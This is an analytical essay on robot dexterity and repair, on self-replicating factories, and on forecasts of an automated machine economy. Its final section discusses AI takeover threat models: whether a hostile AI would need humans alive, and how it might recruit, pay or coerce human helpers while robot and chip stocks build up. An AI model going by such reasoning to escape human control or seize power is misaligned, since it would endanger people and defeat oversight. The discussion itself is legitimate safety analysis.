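His deeper argument is that machine learning succeeded elsewhere with the help of processing that people designed. Speech-to-text programs first divide raw sound into frequency bands, using methods that engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over telephone lines. Image recognition and language models also begin with processing designed around sight and language. No such tradition exists for touch, because nobody has had a way to record it, send it and play it back.

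This is a good reason to expect touch to take longer than vision did, but it doesn't show that robots need to feel what people feel. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentions a common reply that self-driving cars have cameras that are worse than human eyes in some ways, but make up for it with lasers and radar.

Simulation is the cheapest source of practice, but a robot trained in it can't cope with anything the simulation left out, which Jim Fan calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Programmers can add random obstacles such as kerbs, but only ones they have thought of. World models, which are in effect interactive videos learned from recordings of real scenes, include more of the messy detail of real places. Waymo already trains its cars with them. According to the Hindustan Times, however, they work poorly in situations missing from their own training data, which for a repair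 robot would include many of the rare faults.

Simulated practice can work for hands as well as for somersaults. Li and colleagues trained their controller entirely in simulation, running about 62,000 copies of the scene at once. They varied the shape and dynamics of the object and the hand, pushed the object at random, and sometimes briefly froze some of the joints so that the controller couldn't rely on perfect motors. The controller then worked on the real hand without further training, but it performed much worse if they left the freezing out of the simulation. They knew each object's shape in advance, though, whereas a robot doing repairs would not know the exact friction of a particular rusted thread.

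Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, records real work by paying people to wear sensors during their working day, and sometimes offers to cover an employee's whole salary. It also cleans homes, with a free first visit, to record the cleaners. AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai, where people teleoperate robots in mock rooms and a mock convenience store. A mechanic wearing Asimov's sensors would probably produce more useful data about repair than the cleaners or teleoperators do, especially if the sensors measured force.

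The largest source of recordings may eventually be robots in use. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 200,000 hours daily, 500 times as many hours as the household recordings that Black and colleagues used for π0.5. But most of those hours would show common tasks. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). In the hypothetical company with 10,000 repairs a year, the rarest type of repair comes up about once a year, so collecting 176 examples would take more than a century. A hundred such companies that shared their recordings could collect that many in less than two years.

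Fleets are also hard to start, because the robots may not become useful until companies have bought many of them, and companies won't buy that many before then. Teleoperation could make the first robots useful, with an operator taking over whenever the software failed and the software learning from the recordings. If each job took at least six times as long as it would by hand, teleoperation would be affordable only where operators' wages are low or sending a mechanic is very expensive.

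### What language models add

Language models already contain a good deal of information about repair from manuals and forums, and they can break a job into steps. At least in demonstrations, these models let robots plan tasks such as emptying a dishwasher (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In Google DeepMind's tests, a planner with better physical reasoning halved the robots' failure rate without changing their hands.

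Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that he expects to leave long-term planning to companies that make general AI models, while robot companies supply the skills for tasks of five to ten minutes. According to the newsletter, the two may not separate so cleanly, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. This happens all the time in repairs. If a nut feels as though it is about to strip, the planner needs that information, which a camera image alone may not provide. Physical Intelligence's latest model also keeps a memory of at most about 15 minutes of its own work, by compressing what it saw into text, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours.

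OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went beyond planning and controlled the arm itself when it painted the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports Binder's claim that general reasoning carries over to machinery. But the Hindustan Times article omits the number of attempts, the time taken and the amount of human help.

Painting also avoids most of what makes repair difficult. The whole canvas is in view, the brush touches it lightly, and the model can paint over a mistake. Astra didn't have to judge force, feel for something hidden or react to a sudden slip. Speed could also be a problem, because a large model that takes even a second to choose its next movement would react too late to a falling part. A smaller controller could handle the fast movements, as in the robots that Li and colleagues tested, but someone would have to train it for the job.

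A fairer trial would give Astra and an experienced teleoperator the same arm, cameras, and loosening and fitting jobs. Where the operator succeeded and Astra failed, control would be the obstacle. Where both failed, engineers could add touch sensors or try a stronger hand and see which change helped more.

### Different obstacles for different jobs

The evidence doesn't point to a single obstacle for all support work. The table gives what seems to be the main obstacle for each kind, assuming today's robot hardware and ignoring installation costs.

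| Support task | Main obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a site on a fixed route | Body: battery life | The robot can already read the gauges but has to keep returning to its dock |
| Swapping a module designed for robots | Neither, for light modules | Guides and standard fasteners reduce the need for both skill and touch |
| Using tools on light parts in plain view | Control | The same hand did far better with a better controller |
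| Fitting a hose behind a bracket | Both | The robot can't see the thread, and flexible parts are hard to control |
| Freeing a seized nut | Both | It takes force, tough fingers and a sense of when to stop |
| Tracing an intermittent fault | Control | Most of the work is reasoning, memory and deciding what to test |
| Light handling all day, every day | Body: wear | A skilled movement is worth little if the fingers don't last |

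Cotra and Binder are therefore probably right about much of the work that a robot can see and reach, while Brooks and Lee are probably right about work that is hidden, needs force or never ends. The two sides are also closer than they seem. Cotra says she would want to know whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million, because the answer would show whether the problem is knowledge or only cost. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance with bigger knobs. A manufacturer could design its next truck that way, but the trucks already in the mine would keep their cramped engine bays and small, rusty nuts until they were retired.

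## Could machines come to maintain and reproduce themselves, and when?

Even a robot that could repair every truck in the mine would eventually run out of hoses, bearings and computer chips, and people run the factories that make those. To do without people entirely, machines would have to make their own parts and the machines that make those parts. This seems possible in principle, but nobody has come close to building such a system. Forecasts of when it might exist differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different achievements in mind.

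### Von Neumann's machine

In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a machine with an arm and a tape of instructions, surrounded by spare parts. The machine picks up a part and checks whether the tape calls for it. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. If so, it finds the next part it needs and joins the two, repeating this until it has built a second machine like itself. It then copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on.

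*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) recounts a common objection to machines that copy themselves. Such a machine seems to need a complete description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its instruction tape twice. It follows the instructions to build the new machine's body, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the instructions never have to describe the tape.

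Since this was only an informal sketch, von Neumann also devised a version he could treat mathematically. It is a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A square's next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern of squares can build a copy of itself elsewhere in the grid.

Self-copying therefore involves no logical contradiction. But the machine in the sketch is supplied with ready-made parts, and the difficulty of copying depends mostly on how finished the parts are. "Reproduction" would be very simple for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

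### The last few per cent

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group proposed a factory on the Moon that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" by making its own parts from raw soil (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). Some robots would melt the soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and others would dig soil for a chemical plant that extracts the useful elements. A workshop would turn these elements into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts and repair the factory, all under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the seed would produce 100 tons of its own components every year. If the number of seeds then doubled annually, there would be 512 ten years after the landing.

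The group treated closure, the share of a production system's needs that it can supply itself, as something engineers could calculate and improve. Freitas and Zachary divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory with solar cells and a chemical plant but no software to run them would lack closure in information, and people on Earth would have to control it. Freitas and Zachary also distinguish between making every kind of part, making enough of each, and making them fast enough.

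A factory can have a high closure figure and still lack enough of one element to copy itself at the planned rate. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the factory's mass but only 0.1% of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers half of the element from the soil it processes. The factory then has to process 20 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of new factory. If it can process only ten, it gets half as much of the element as it needs. By Freitas and Zachary's measure, closure is still 99.5%, provided the other elements are plentiful. But if every copy needs the full amount, the factory can build copies at only half the planned rate.

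Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90–96% closure was possible for factories that didn't have to copy themselves. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts". These included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to make but light enough to send from Earth.

The last few per cent are the hardest because each gap tends to open others. *Are self-replicating machines feasible?* defines full closure as making every component and also all the tools that make the components. A chip weighs a few grams, but a factory that makes its own chips needs machines for growing crystals, etching patterns and purifying chemicals, and each of those contains parts that the factory may not be able to make either. If every kind of part requires λ new kinds on average, a design that starts with n kinds ends up with:

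total kinds of part = n / (1 − λ)

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds, it grows to 2,000 when λ is 0.5 and to 10,000 when λ is 0.9. If λ reaches 1, the list never ends. The sum has the same form as the one for machines that repair repair machines, but here λ probably rises as closure improves, because engineers start with brackets and beams, which need few new tools, and leave the chips until last.

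If the factory has to import its vitamins, even a small gap in closure turns exponential growth into steady growth once deliveries from Earth can't keep up. At 96% closure, each new seed needs four tons from Earth, so 512 seeds making 512 more each year need about 2,050 tons a year. If rockets can deliver only 40 tons a year, the factory can add only ten seeds a year, however much soil and sunlight there is.

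The world economy makes all its own machines, with people doing part of the work. Freitas and Zachary note that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. Designers can try to shrink it by using fewer materials and simpler parts. For example, *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a lunar machine that is designed around a list of materials available on the Moon and uses 3D printing to make its major components.

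### Robots made of bars

Working machines can already do part of what von Neumann described. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built bar-shaped modules that are 28 centimetres long, can stretch by about half and attach to one another with magnets. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined together, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. The researchers also showed how such a robot could drop a dead bar and replace it with one it found.

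Few damaged robots can swap out their own modules like this. But a person controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, sometimes by triggering pre-programmed movements. The researchers had also used simulations to find a ledge and an obstacle that would make the folding more likely to succeed. Every bar came already fitted with motors, a battery and a microcontroller. In NASA's terms, the robots had no closure in information and very little in matter.

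Wyder and colleagues don't claim that their robots make their own parts, since their definition of robot metabolism lets a robot take in ready-made ones. One of them, Hod Lipson, said in a Columbia Engineering press release that robots must ultimately learn to take care of themselves because they can't rely on people to do it. His team's robots still depended on people to make the bars they used as parts.

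### Self-sufficient AI

At the start of 2026, Cotra proposed a much more demanding milestone called self-sufficient AI. It means a set of AI systems, chips, robots, power plants and factories that could keep reproducing itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She chose it partly because AI systems would have to reach it before they could kill everyone without also destroying themselves.

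Just to keep running, these systems would have to repair and eventually replace the power grid, their chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch circuits on the wafers and build new data centres. Over a longer period, they would have to find new materials when old sources ran out and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra's definition therefore requires full closure for an entire industrial system, including all the support work that people do for machines today.

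The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do. AI might be able to run power plants through robots while people still ran all of them. If those people stopped working, the power might fail before the AI could build enough robots to take over. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between what AI could do and what it is used for to last, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

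### How fast a machine economy could grow

If machines could do all the work of making machines, their number could grow exponentially, like that of the lunar seeds. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), presented as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to come in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and advising them in real time. Better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The third uses very small machines, which might copy themselves within days, as fruit flies do.

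Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to first double in the second stage. One way compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as that capital was worth. They reduce this to about a year or less because they think AI could run the same equipment two to four times as productively.

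The other way to estimate the doubling time starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night as well as a very productive worker, it does about $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories also take time and money to build, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. Elsewhere in the note, they conclude that the first doubling would probably take "a few years", so they don't treat one year as precise. The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

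Binder has made a more detailed estimate with input-output analysis, a method from the 1930s for tracking what every industry buys from every other. He uses US government tables that cover 402 industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of his argument, sets out the method:

1. For each industry, he takes its purchases from all the others per dollar of output. A dollar of steel, for instance, needs a certain amount of ore, coal and electricity.
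2. He adds the buildings and equipment the industry needs for each dollar of yearly output, and the amount that wears out every year.
3. He removes the workers and adds what would replace them, mainly robots, computing and electricity. His central assumption is that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees.
4. He assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and then finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest with all of them growing at the same rate.

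With only one industry, the last step would be a single line. If each dollar of output uses up a dollars of materials and d dollars of worn-out equipment, and needs k dollars of equipment in place, the growth rate is:

g = (1 − a − d) / k

If an industry spends 50 cents of each dollar of output on materials and 5 cents on replacing worn equipment, it has 45 cents left to invest. If a dollar of yearly output requires 75 cents of equipment, the industry can grow at a rate of 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6 a year, and double in about 14 months. Binder does the same calculation for about 400 industries at once, which accounts for the way a shortage of machine tools, for example, can hold back all the industries that use them.

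The table gives his results after he allows for poorer ores and for the time it takes to build factories.

| How hard factories run | Doubling time if the economy reinvests everything | Doubling time if people also consume more |
|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

An economy could not grow this fast right away, because today's industries make too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change and finds that energy output would probably take about four years to double, then about two more to double again.

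### What the growth estimates assume about maintenance

Binder accounts for wear in his second step by deducting the equipment that needs replacing. He assumes that a machine lasts the same number of years however hard it works. If wear depended on use instead, annual growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower when factories run as in an emergency, and about nine points lower if they never stop. Both reductions are small compared with growth rates of 60% or more. Davidson and Hadshar do not include repairs in their estimate for the humanoid. If upkeep took a quarter of what the robot earned, the robot would pay for itself in nearly seven months instead of five.

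Both estimates assume that machines can do all the labour of maintenance. In Binder's model, robots replace mechanics and all other workers, and he expects them to service equipment faster than human crews. His tables can show how much a repair costs, but not whether a robot can free a seized nut. A person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on an effective altruism forum thought Binder had shown that such fast growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems right. Binder himself writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be correct.

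The tables could also hide a gap in closure, because they measure purchases in dollars and combine thousands of products into each industry. The model ignores trade, so it treats any special machine that the United States imports as something its own industry could make in the usual way. One reader of *Part 1* objected that advanced chip factories, which are very complex and slow to build, might be the real bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could spend far more on them without slowing down much. This answers the objection about cost, but money doesn't immediately produce people or machines that know how to run a chip factory.

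Fast growth could reduce the need for repair. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that companies buy equipment that lasts for decades partly because interest rates are low. At an interest rate of 5%, a machine that lasts 30 years is worth about 3.5 times as much as one that lasts five. At 60%, it is worth only about 5% more, because money invested elsewhere grows so quickly that the later income adds little to the machine's value today. Companies in an economy that doubled every year would therefore buy cheap machines and replace them rather than repair them, as armies do with expendable drones. They would still have to clear away the broken machines and install the new ones.

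### If one task in 20 still needs a person

Binder also considers what would happen if automation stopped just short of complete. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. In general, if people must do a share f of the work, the same workforce can support:

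maximum output = current output / f

| Share of work that needs people | Growth before labour runs short | Time to get there if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 years |

In the hypothetical fleet of 50 haul trucks, repairs took 12,000 of the 312,000 hours of labour a year. If all the drivers could become mechanics, the same workforce could keep 26 driverless fleets of that size in repair.

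Once the limit is reached, output can keep doubling every year only if f halves every year. Binder expects that somebody will probably have found out how to automate the last tasks by the time the machine economy has grown 20-fold. He may be right, since the rewards would be enormous and there would be far more AI to work on the problem. But the last tasks would be the ones that had proved hardest to automate, so success with the first 95% is only weak evidence that the final 5% would be automated on time.

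Lee's strongest objection to this kind of calculation is that the tasks left for people are scattered. Cotra and Lee discuss mines, logging, telephone poles and the crawl spaces where people run cables. Lee argues that if a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%.

To illustrate his objection with numbers, suppose a mine has 20 workers, who together work 800 hours a week, and machines take over 95% of the work. One person could do the remaining 40 hours, but if those hours come at unpredictable times and the mine can't wait, somebody has to be present for all 168 hours of the week. The mine then needs 21% of its old labour, so output can grow less than fivefold before workers run short. If the remaining work needs two different specialists on hand, the limit is about 2.4-fold.

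The effect is smaller for bigger sites. If the mine grows fivefold, the remaining work comes to 200 hours a week, so having someone always present requires little or no extra labour. A company could also send one crew around several nearby mines. Scattering weakens Binder's argument most where growth means many small, distant sites, as with telephone poles, and least where it means bigger factories. It lowers the limit on growth, but for much of heavy industry that limit probably remains far above today's output.

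For self-sufficient AI, however, even a very small f is too much. An economy could grow 20-fold with people doing one task in 20, and still stop within weeks if all those people disappeared. Lee thinks this kind of partial automation is more likely. He expects companies to combine specialised robots, which are cheaper and easier to repair, with a person who brings the parts, unloads the truck or fixes the machine when it breaks. Automation could then cover 95% to 99% of most jobs for a long time without reaching 100%.

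Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will fill the gaps. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but training on a very broad range of text made coding, conversation and essay writing possible at about the same time. If physical work follows the same pattern, nobody will need to develop a separate machine for each kind of job, such as work on telephone poles or in crawl spaces. Today's general-purpose robots fail most of the difficult tasks they haven't practised. Those results don't yet show that physical work will follow the pattern, but they don't rule it out.

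### What chip workers know

Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the factories, because it would lack what thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Xerox's technicians had the same sort of knowledge about photocopiers, which are far simpler.

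Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work by the time it could be self-sufficient, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra adds that an AI with much greater general ability could work out what it didn't know by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes, even if it did the job badly at first.

The first reply seems better. Lee's example shows what would happen if the workers vanished today, while they still hold the knowledge. If AI had already been running the factories for years, it would have most of that knowledge and some that people never had. But this depends on companies having an incentive to automate, which Lee doubts. He isn't sure a chip factory would run much faster without its workers, and their wages are only some of its costs. Clara Collier, the interviewer, points out that the United States has had trouble finding trained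 people for its new chip factories. Cotra adds that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, can make. Software that could do the work of experienced staff would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make any single factory faster.

A chip factory also depends on thousands of more ordinary products, such as valves, seals and cleaning chemicals. Making each one may involve unwritten tricks, but the incentive to record them is weaker because few of the manufacturers would earn much by doing so.

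The second reply is also limited by the time experiments take. If a batch of chips needs three months to go through the factory, an AI that changes one setting and waits for the result can run only four experiments a year. It could test many settings in parallel and learn from measurements along the way, but intelligence alone wouldn't move the wafers through the factory faster. The factory would also have to keep its own equipment working during these experiments.

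### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph | A robot that can assemble its own siblings | In less than two years |
| Cotra | AI that could survive and grow without any people | Possibly within five years, and more likely than not within ten |
| Lee | The same | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; median 50 years; a 10–20% chance of never |

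All three forecasts date from 2026 or close to it. Gajewski's, which the Hindustan Times reports, has the shortest timescale but is the least demanding. He reasons that by the time a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, AI will already be able to link them into complex tasks. A robot that assembled another like itself from motors, batteries and chips that people had delivered would fulfil his forecast. That is roughly what von Neumann's machine does in its sea of parts, and it would leave nearly all of the closure problem unsolved. Gajewski's forecast could therefore come true within two years without contradicting Lee's forecast for the next 20.

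Cotra and Lee do contradict each other, because they have the same milestone in mind. They disagree partly about how many robots AI would need. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid that works as well as a person to between 100 million and a billion of them. Cotra believes companies already make at least thousands of humanoids a year, and production could grow steadily, as it did for solar panels.

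If companies made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year after that, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after nearly 17. Yearly doubling therefore fits Cotra's forecast if AI needs 10 million robots, and Lee's estimate of the time needed to expand production if it needs a billion. Production starts faster in the model in *Part 2* of Binder's series, where investors put so much money into building robots that there are more than 20 million about four years after full automation becomes possible.

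Durability matters less than one might expect while production is growing this quickly. If each robot lasted only two years, about three-quarters of those made in the first ten years would still be working at the end, because most would be new. But if each had to go back to the factory after only a week, as in Lee's example, the stock would never build up. At some lifetime between a week and two years, wear would start to prevent growth as well as add expense.

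The larger disagreement is about whether any company already has a robot worth copying. Lee thinks none does and finds it hard to say how long the wait will be, though he accepts that growth in production is fairly predictable after that point. If Cotra is right that the main obstacle is software, better software could make existing robots useful very quickly. She also thinks that AI far more intelligent than people might skip humanoids and invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. This possibility makes very early dates harder to dismiss, but there is much less evidence about it.

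### The record of earlier forecasts

Lee bases his caution largely on driverless vehicles. He recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%. That hundredfold reduction in errors would take 6.6 years if errors halved every year, but more than 13 if they halved every two years. A forecaster who was slightly wrong about the pace could therefore miss the date by most of a decade. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects it to take years more before most taxis are driverless, because companies need to build factories and get permission from regulators.

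Lee had earlier overestimated how quickly a simpler robot would spread. Six years before the conversation with Cotra, he visited a university where Starship, a delivery company, was using small robots to carry food along the pavements, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well even then, and the company has grown a great deal since, but they are still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that they were held back by problems with reliability and repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin profits.

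Forecasts about self-copying machines have a worse record. In the mid-1970s, a Japanese government study of unmanned factories listed "self-reproduction" among its goals, with a crew of ten in place of about 750 workers. In 1980, *Self-replicating systems*, by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro of NASA, set out a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate such machines. Nobody has built the proposed lunar factory or anything like it on Earth. More modest plans from those years were more realistic. The Japanese company FANUC announced in 1980 that it would open a plant where robots made other robots, but people would still supervise them. The plant would start with about 100 supervisors and later expand to 200 people, less than a tenth of the number an ordinary factory with the same output would need.

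This record is a good reason to expect delays, but it doesn't show how long they will be. The forecasters of 1980 had no software that could learn a new task from a few hours of demonstrations, as Physical Intelligence's robots now do. People have also been too pessimistic about machines, as they were about computer vision before 2012. Driverless taxis did arrive, so the people who expected them were wrong mainly about the date. Lee's median of 50 years seems too long if general-purpose robots improve in the next decade as language models did in the last one. Cotra's ten years leaves little time for setbacks in any of the steps, from building better hands to recording what chip workers know.

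Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Both would track how many humanoids are produced and how capable they are, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and ease of repair. Cotra would also like somebody to map everything that keeps AI running, from mines and power plants to chip factories, and count the people it depends on, who she guesses number in the tens of millions today. She would repeat the count over time, because a dull machine that replaces pumps in power stations might lower it more than a robot that folds laundry perfectly, which might not lower it at all.

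## What does dependence on human support mean for power and safety?

If AI relies on tens of millions of people, as Cotra guesses, then killing everyone would also shut down the AI. This suggests that even a hostile AI would have to keep humanity alive. But it could still need people without giving them any say in what it does, and so could a government that owns autonomous weapons.

### Would a hostile AI have to keep people alive?

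Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied in a post that both sides can lose a conflict. Without people, power stations would stop. Most AI runs on graphics processors that last about five to seven years, and nobody would replace them. An AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too, though more slowly.

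If the AI hoped to learn the missing skills afterwards, it would be staking its future on abilities it had never tested, according to AI Impacts. Perfect robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still can't make chips. If the AI practised first, people would probably notice, because an AI running its own chip factory is much easier to detect than one lying about its goals.

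All this applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because it has to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might destroy both people and itself, but such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

A reader of the post objected that it doesn't help estimate how long an AI would need people and overlooks obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. How long an AI would need people depends partly on existing stocks of robots and chips. Suppose an AI needs 10 million robots to run everything and has 20,000 when people disappear. If the number doubles every year, it will reach 10 million in about nine years. If chips last six years on average and are equally likely to fail in any month, about 22% of them will still work by then, which may well be enough to direct the robots. But the AI would have to start building more robots at once, in factories that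 had just lost their staff, and the power could fail within weeks. Existing stocks would therefore mainly help an AI that was already close to self-sufficient.

An AI could also pay, persuade or force people to do the work. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all the relevant people, in many countries, not just a small group it had selected. Cotra takes the possibility more seriously, writing in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did key physical tasks. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI needs independent robots to rule a world without people, but not to rule over people. Dependence may protect humanity from extinction for a while, but it gives much less protection against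 a takeover.

### Ten million helpers or a thousand

An AI that needed 10 million human helpers would have to win over about one in every 800 people alive, while one that needed 1,000 would have to win over only one in eight million. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra says it matters whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible.

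The helpers would also need the right skills. If 50,000 people could maintain a certain kind of chip-making machine and the AI needed 1,000 of them, it would have to win over one in 50. Cotra describes a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency that would remove this obstacle. An AI with the knowledge of an engineer or mechanic would tell a thousand unskilled people what to do, using head-mounted cameras and earpieces.

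Having an AI direct inexperienced human helpers would avoid much of the trouble with robot hands. If a haul truck's hose burst, the AI could identify the hose, give the steps in order and warn about stored pressure, while the helper felt for the thread behind the bracket. But a beginner would lack a mechanic's feel for a stiff nut, and the AI couldn't supply it through a camera. Such helpers would probably manage many routine repairs and ruin some of the difficult ones.

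Lee agrees that AI could run a society in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, if people were willing, which he hopes they wouldn't be. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. If 1,000 were enough, he argues, the AI could instead use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Cotra explains that she means millions of robots, with thousands of people doing the tasks left over. Lee doubts this too, because those tasks are scattered around the world.

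He is probably right about an economy like today's. Working in shifts around the clock, 10,000 people could cover only about 2,400 sites, and the United States alone has more than 10,000 power stations. But an AI population might need far fewer sites if it had no use for most of what the economy makes.

Workers who follow spoken instructions from an earpiece could also lose bargaining power long before the number of jobs falls. A company can't easily replace an engineer with 20 years' experience, but it can find someone else to follow instructions within a day.

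### Being needed and having a say

People have leverage over an AI if they can withhold something it needs. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how long this could last. Suppose an AI cares nothing about people and could produce a fraction θ of its maximum output without them. If it gives people a share x of all resources in exchange for their help, it can produce 1 − x. The exchange pays only if 1 − x is greater than θ. A deal that leaves people better off than before AI is therefore possible only if:

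θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Here x̄ is the share of resources people need to keep working, and x_h is the share that makes them as well off as they were before AI. If x̄ is 10% and x_h is 20%, θ has to be below 0.8 for people's help to be worth 20% of all resources to the AI. At θ = 0.9, the AI would still produce more with their help than without it, but the extra output would be less than that 20%. Even below the threshold, people may not get a good deal, because they are guaranteed only what they would have if bargaining failed, and conflict with the AI could leave them with less than they had before.

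This calculation treats humanity as a single bargainer, but real people have to organise. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI systems that share software and hardware, so many fail together. People help them recover. If the AI can't repair itself at all, it can't wipe out humanity in this model, because repairs stop as people die and the next failures shrink the AI population. In one simulation, people declined until the AI collapsed, then recovered, after which the AI population began to grow again. When the AI could do some of its own repairs, the outcome depended on chance, and people came out ahead in 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

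In Lo and Zhao's model, people can encourage AI systems to behave better by repairing only those that have helped them. But someone has to check which systems have helped, and everyone benefits whether or not they do any checking. In the model, this free riding can eventually end the checking. Strikes have the same problem, since a mechanic who keeps working still gets paid and also gains if the strike succeeds.

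AI systems might have less trouble organising. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that systems no more capable than people could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and could have the advantage if they coordinated.

Millions of people do essential work but have little power over the people who depend on it. In the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but a worker who strikes risks losing the right to stay. Horses were essential to farming and war for centuries but had no leverage, because they couldn't plan to withhold their work.

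### Would mechanics be able to stop a coup?

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) considers how people might use AI to seize a government. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did their work and obeyed one leader, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

Binder makes a similar argument about ordinary government. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has supported political accountability. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every ruler in that position. An automated economy would need no workers to build weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with a head start could also outgun a much larger one, because if output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean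 four times the production.

Until automation is complete, support workers can refuse to work, but their refusal takes effect more slowly than a soldier's. Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones that each fly ten hours a day, with a mean time between failures of 500 hours. If all the mechanics walked out, about 870 drones would still work after a week, 550 after a month and 165 after three months. Coups often succeed or fail within days, so the mechanics would probably be too late to stop one. They might still make it difficult for the new rulers to control a hostile country for long.

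| Who refuses | When the force weakens | What would reduce their leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who fire the weapons | Immediately | Autonomous weapons |
| Staff who charge, fuel and load them | Within hours or days | Automated docks and loading |
| Mechanics | Over weeks | Spare machines, module swaps, replacement staff |
| Workers who make parts and new weapons | Over months | Stockpiles, imports, automated factories |

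Support workers helped to defeat a coup in Germany in March 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. A general strike cut off transport, gas, water and electricity, and many officials refused to work for him. Kapp's troops still had working weapons, but he couldn't govern and gave up after four days.

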